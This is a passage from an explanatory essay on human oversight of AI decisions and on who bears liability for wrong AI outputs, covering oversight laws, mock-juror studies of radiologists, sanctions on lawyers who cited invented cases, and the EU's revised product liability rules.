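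These laws generally let AI approve care without a clinician. This is a reasonable use of clinicians' limited attention, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. The laws leave a large gap because federal law generally keeps state insurance rules from applying to health plans in which employers pay workers' medical claims themselves, and these plans cover most Americans with insurance through work.

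### The rules side by side

| Law | Who must review | What they must be able to do | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | People the deployer assigns, and at least two for remote biometric identification | Understand and interpret the system, disregard or reverse its output, stop it | System logs for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation, if a person asks for it after an automated decision | Intervene, hear the person's side, reconsider | The organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies |
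| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | As under the GDPR | As under the GDPR | As under the GDPR, and ICO guidance looks for signs of genuine assessment |
| California privacy rules (from January 2027 for existing uses) | Someone at the business, if it wants to stay outside the rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, change the decision | No set record of each review |
| FDA guidance | The clinician who receives the recommendation | Review its basis without relying primarily on it | The developer's account of the software's purpose, logic and evidence |
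| California insurance law | A physician or other competent licensed professional | Decide medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances | The regulator can inspect the AI tool, and the insurer must review its performance periodically |

These rules are much more demanding about reviewers and their powers than about proof that the review works. An organisation can comply with most of them by hiring qualified people, giving them authority and keeping records, without learning whether the reviewers catch 20% or 80% of errors.

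### Green's objection

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms more acceptable, because officials can promise that a human will catch the mistakes. If she doesn't, the agency and the company that built the algorithm can blame her. (The next section covers who actually answers for such errors.)

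He would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Experiments support much of Green's first claim. Reviewers often miss most of the errors, although "can't" is too strong for very experienced radiologists or for people checking garbled numbers against a table. Banks also cites research in which professionals overseeing the AI they used repeatedly failed to prevent biased decisions. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it assumes that governments would have rejected or fixed some of these algorithms if they couldn't point to a human reviewer. They might instead have used them without a reviewer. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one interviewee says that too many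 people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking. That fits Green's account, but it is one person's impression.

His objection is strongest where human review lets an organisation avoid other duties, as it can under the GDPR, the UK Act, California's privacy rules and the FDA exemption. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses loans to 50 people. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors, like B in the earlier example, would correct 10 of the refusals. Now suppose there is no reviewer, but applicants have a right to contest. If 30% of the 50 use it and 80% of those succeed, 12 get their loans. With both, about 20 would. But if B's involvement counts as meaningful, Article 22 no longer gives applicants the right to contest, so adding a reviewer leaves them slightly worse off. Lawmakers could fix this by giving people the right to contest a significant decision whether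 or not a human was involved.

This objection applies less to the AI Act, because human involvement doesn't exempt a system from the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and the quality of training data. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to address particularly the risks that remain after a company has met those requirements. But it doesn't clearly require the evidence that Green wants, and a company could still satisfy a regulator with a well-designed override button that reviewers rarely use.

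### Evidence and a way to object

Defenders of these duties can reply that, besides catching errors in the moment, the duties create records and give people something to argue about in court. OQ could challenge SCHUFA's secrecy because Article 22 comes with a right to information about the logic behind an automated decision. Uber's drivers could make the company explain who had reviewed their cases, and Uber lost partly because it had no good answer. In 2025, the CJEU strengthened the right to information in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

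A bad review process is much easier to challenge when the law defines a good one, which is a good reply to the criticism that oversight rules achieve nothing. It is a weaker reply to the criticism that the rules leave flawed systems in use, because a court case usually comes years after the decision. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. A case also needs someone who knows enough to bring it, and most people who lose a job or a loan because of an AI will never see the log.

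Records can also make poor oversight look diligent, for example if trained staff log ten thousand approvals but spend two seconds on each and are never tested on whether they can spot a mistake. Results from tests with seeded errors would be harder to misread and would provide much of the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. Of the regulators discussed here, the ICO comes closest to asking for such tests. It suggests mystery shopping, but the law doesn't require it.

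## Who answers for a wrong AI output that a person accepted?

So far, the person or organisation that used the output has usually answered for it. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented, and an English police chief retired after false evidence from a chatbot helped justify a ban on football fans. The companies that build AI have seldom had to pay. New EU rules on defective products will make claims against these companies easier, but mainly when someone is injured. The rules cover products marketed after 9 December 2026.

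### Doctors who follow an AI and doctors who overrule it

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the American boards that license and discipline doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason, because following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record why and be ready to defend the decision. If the AI is too complex for anyone to trace its reasoning, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

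State medical boards have power over doctors but not over software companies, which partly explains why the policy puts so much responsibility on doctors. The policy covers who answers to a medical board, not who compensates a patient, and it gives little guidance when no doctor is involved. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), a new group will reassess the policy, focusing particularly on AI tools that work with little or no supervision by a doctor.

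In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) questions whether doctors can still check AI output as the policy expects. He cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Experienced doctors might catch more. But negligence law usually compares a doctor with an ordinary competent colleague, and if ordinary colleagues miss five errors out of six, it is hard to call a doctor negligent for missing one. The patient might then have no claim against the doctor, however serious the harm.

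A doctor can increase their legal risk by following an AI or by overruling it. HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization* summarises an analysis by Nicholson Price and colleagues, which found that if a patient comes to harm, the doctor is at greater risk of a lawsuit after rejecting an AI's recommendation of standard care for more tailored treatment, or after accepting its recommendation of unusual care. The legally cautious choice is therefore to use AI only to confirm standard care, which gives up any benefit from cases where the AI's recommendation is better than standard care.

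In a 2021 experiment with 2,000 American adults, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how ordinary people judge such cases. A doctor who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care had a lower risk of liability than one who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly reduce the risk. So jurors may be more willing than the legal analysis suggests to excuse a doctor who follows an AI's advice to depart from standard care.

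### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran a more recent experiment on radiologists, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, more than 1,300 people read about two imaginary lawsuits and decided whether the radiologist was liable. In one case the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other an abnormality in the chest that turned out to be lung cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the problem, and whether the participants learned how often it made mistakes. For the brain bleed, these were the results:

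| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | About 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses problems | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, also a larger share than when the AI had missed it (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

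Overruling an AI that was right therefore raised the share of participants who found against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points compared with having no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong lowered that share by at most six points, and half the participants still found against the radiologist. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid losing a lawsuit would act on every AI flag.

The jurors may have been fair. If software found the bleed, that is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have found it, and the flag gave her a reason to look again. However, the jurors saw only a flag that turned out to be right. If bleeds are rare, most flags may be false alarms, like 99 of the 107 in the earlier example where 1% of outputs were wrong. In that case, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right, but her correct dismissals don't lead to lawsuits.

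Telling participants the AI's error rate partly corrected for this, making them less likely to side with the patient. Bernstein attributes the original results to a belief that AI "gets everything perfect". In a real trial, a lawyer can only use an error rate if somebody has measured and disclosed it.

The team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist read the scan. The team gave 282 people the brain bleed case, in which an AI had correctly flagged the scan. Half read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. The others read that she looked at it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. In both versions, she missed the bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

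*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she looked twice. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0002). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 52.9% is close to the result with no AI. Because the radiologist who looked twice also formed a view before seeing the AI's, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

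Looking twice, once before seeing the AI's answer and once after, requires physicians to form their own answer first. In the heart-sound study, answering first did not help physicians catch the AI's mistakes. Jurors seem to reward a procedure that looks careful, which is reasonable only if it helps catch mistakes. A hospital could therefore adopt this one and reduce its legal risk, but still miss just as many bleeds.

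All these participants read a short summary and answered alone online. Real jurors hear experts and lawyers for both sides and then deliberate, and most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. The differences between the versions are better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to each version.

Fear of a verdict can still change what doctors do. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients suffer the discomfort and anxiety of extra tests as a result. If a radiologist ordered follow-up for every flag at those rates, 99 healthy patients would get it along with eight ill ones. That may well be worthwhile for a possible brain bleed but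 may not be for a minor abnormality, and the radiologist's own legal risk is a bad guide to whether follow-up is worthwhile.

### The doctors' proposed shield

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients even though the physicians used them as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harm if they require doctors to use a particular product. The AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make the customer cover the vendor's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should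 be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

The proposal is strongest where a hospital requires the AI and the doctor can't verify its inputs, for example when it was given incomplete laboratory results. Much depends on what counts as using the product "as intended". If the instructions require the doctor to check every output, a doctor who accepts a wrong one hasn't used the product as intended, so the shield doesn't apply. If they require no check, the shield could protect a doctor who ignored an obvious mistake.

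Protecting doctors from liability could also leave patients with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The tool's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a state protected doctors and let such agreements protect developers, the patient's family would have at most a claim against the hospital. The AMA wants developers to pay instead, but a legislature could protect doctors without adopting that part of the proposal.

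Hospitals and AI developers are already arguing over who is liable for AI errors. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, describes a "standoff" over who will be responsible for AI agents. He says that in most states it is currently the healthcare provider. He also mentions Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has taken out malpractice insurance. If more developers do this, insurers will have a reason to measure how often the developers' products are wrong.

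Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for a bad outcome from AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible and 41% favoured sharing the responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have had much less difficulty assigning responsibility when the person is a lawyer. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and it produced several court decisions that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. After the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the decisions, the two men at first stood by them. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to the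 judges whose names appeared on the false opinions.

The judge objected that the lawyers had not checked ChatGPT's output and had defended it after others raised doubts. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. LoDuca's second review added nothing because he relied on Schwartz, who had relied on ChatGPT.

The English High Court considered two cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist in a housing claim against a London council. She denied knowingly using AI, but the court did not accept her explanation. An earlier judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist.

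The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It decided against contempt proceedings but made clear that they were possible in future. It also found that guidance on AI was not enough alone, and warned that in later cases it would ask whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent this. That moves some of the responsibility from the person who failed to check to the people who run the organisation.

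Publicity hasn't stopped the problem. Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about the New York case at the time, recalls hoping that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases, which listed 206 in July 2025, according to NPR (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

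More lawyers now use AI, and opponents and judges have learned to look for invented cases, so this tenfold rise doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. It also includes people who represented themselves.

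Courts are becoming less tolerant of lawyers who file AI errors, although the penalties are often small. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks of AI "is no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion. In January 2026, Judge Linda Kevins of New York pointed out that these mistakes also waste the court's and the other side's time and money.

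It is fair to blame lawyers for an invented case, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether it exists in a few minutes, and lawyers have the authority to remove it. Other errors are harder to find. A real case may not support the argument, or the AI may have left out a later decision that overturned it. Specialised research tools, which search a legal database before they write, can also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, and points to *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeals court ruling, as an example. A lawyer who pays for such a tool has a better excuse for trusting it, though not for signing a filing without reading the cases.

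### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had classified the match as high risk, and the force's intelligence report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never happened.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and blamed one person's mistake. In January 2026 he apologised and admitted that the false match came from Microsoft Copilot, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). The home secretary said she no longer had confidence in him, and he retired within days. The force blocked Copilot, but GB News' *Police STILL working with AI tool used to support Maccabi fan ban* reports that more than 20 other forces kept using it.

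eNCA's *UK police chief blames AI for error in evidence* reports that several pieces of the evidence for the fan ban were flawed, besides the match that Copilot invented. The group might well have imposed the ban without that match, so OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) oversimplifies by attributing the ban to Copilot's false information. The OECD piece is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. Guildford's retirement is weak evidence of how Britain punishes AI errors, because he had misled MPs about where the mistake came from.

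The error got past several people. Whoever used Copilot could have checked the fixture in a minute. The European Conservative's *Police Used AI To Ban Israeli Fans* notes that the Safety Advisory Group approved the ban, but by the time the claim reached the group, it was part of a police intelligence report. Without a label showing that the claim came from Copilot, the group's members had no reason to treat it as a chatbot's answer. The fans were the most directly affected, since they lost the chance to see the match.

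### A refund and a lawsuit

When an organisation sells work under its own name, its client usually doesn't need to know which employee trusted the AI. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report that it had agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 for. The report assessed an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor he knew of with a nonexistent book on a subject outside her field. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

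In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used GPT-4o for some of the work. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, a mild penalty for a firm that sells its judgment. The department maintained that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a sound recommendation can have an invented reference. But neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication, and it was an outside expert who found them, because he knew the field.

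In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over an algorithm called nH Predict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. The families alleged that the company used these estimates to cut off care too early, and that managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and that clinicians make the coverage decisions.

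The families also allege that the algorithm is wrong 90% of the time. They base that figure on the share of appealed denials that the company reversed, and they say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be far lower.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the algorithm made the decisions. The contract claim rests on plan documents that promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians, so a company that promises human review may have to show that humans made the decisions. If managers did hold staff to within 1% of the prediction, the staff could not meaningfully override it.

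### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for when a person is blamed for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. In Elish's comparison, a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while the nearest human protects the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take control and stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and that they had to take over at an especially difficult moment.

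Medicine may be creating a similar role for doctors. Christopher Myers and colleagues argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls how the technology is used. They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers called the burden on physicians "almost superhuman". His co-author Shefali Patil told Medical Economics that doctors have to perfectly interpret a technology that "even its creators can’t fully explain".

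The cases above only partly fit Elish's idea. Schwartz was not a crumple zone, because he had the time, knowledge and authority to check his citations. In Birmingham, the chief constable took most of the blame, rather than the person who typed the question. Deloitte itself repaid its client, and the families sued UnitedHealth, not its case managers. Organisations can't always shift the blame to the person nearest the error. The idea fits better when that person had no meaningful way to override the output. Cigna's doctors, who reportedly spent about a second on each denial, would be an example if the company had left them to take the blame.

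### Should the reviewer pay?

The best argument for individual responsibility is that it gives people a reason to check an AI's answers. A lawyer whose client pays for every mistake has little selfish reason to check, but the threat of a fine provides one. If the law excused anyone who relied on a reputable AI, many would stop checking. Professionals also charge for their judgment, and nobody else knows enough about a particular patient or lawsuit to decide whether an AI's answer fits.

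Liability can give people more reason to check an AI's output, but it doesn't make the check better at finding errors. The threat of a fine does some good with legal citations, because a lawyer who looks up every one will find nearly all the invented ones. Fear alone won't help a doctor find the mistake in a plausible but wrong diagnosis. She can order more tests, or agree with the AI more often if that is safer in court. In signal detection terms, the threat moves her threshold for accepting the AI's answer without improving her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Mock jurors' decisions suggest that the threat may make her more likely to accept the AI's answer.

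An employer or other deployer often has more control over the result than the reviewer does. It chooses the AI, sets the workload and can test its reviewers with seeded errors. It also sees thousands of cases, while each reviewer sees only her own. In the brain bleed experiment, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether she looked at the scan before seeing the AI's flag. In practice, the hospital's software may determine which she sees first.

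In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer from its website's chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt could have read the page. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him about Can$650 in damages. It found that a customer has no reason to suspect that one part of a company's website is less reliable than another.

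By this reasoning, if the shop's own AI assistant told the woman she had sixty days to return her boots, the shop should honour that answer. If a general chatbot told her, the shop had promised her nothing. Her complaint would be against the chatbot's developer, which has probably warned her that the chatbot can make mistakes.

Developers have a fair argument against having to compensate people for every wrong answer they accept. They can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model or know which answers people will check. If they had to pay for every such error, they might stop their models from answering medical questions, and many people would lose good advice. But only the developer can correct a fault for all its users at once, and it often knows best where its model fails. It also has a weak case for blaming users if it advertised its product as good enough to rely on. Public Citizen's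 *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) objects that AI health companies market "AI doctors" while trying to avoid the accountability that real doctors have.

These arguments support dividing responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. A reviewer should answer for mistakes that she had the evidence, time and authority to catch. A deployer should answer if it denied her any of these, and a developer should answer for faults that it knew about or could have found by testing. Proving which of these happened is hard, and a patient usually has no access to the hospital's logs or the developer's tests.

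### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses part of this problem by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

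Under two other provisions, a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and that liability isn't reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A clause like the one in Alabama would therefore not defeat a patient's claim. If defective software misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim full compensation from the developer, who may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

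The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the client of a lawyer who cited invented cases or someone whose loan an AI wrongly refused. It also wouldn't have helped the Maccabi fans, even if they had been in the EU.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot's wrong answer counts as a defect. The directive's preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled under the older directive that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. Courts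 will have to decide whether a chatbot that gave the same advice would be defective software, because its purpose is to produce answers, or whether its answer would be information, like the column.

Courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A patient whose doctor accepts a defective AI's advice without checking may therefore recover full compensation from the developer, while a patient who asks the same AI at home and doesn't check may recover less or nothing. The second patient was less able than a doctor to notice the error, and a court could take that into account by asking what someone without medical training should have doubted.
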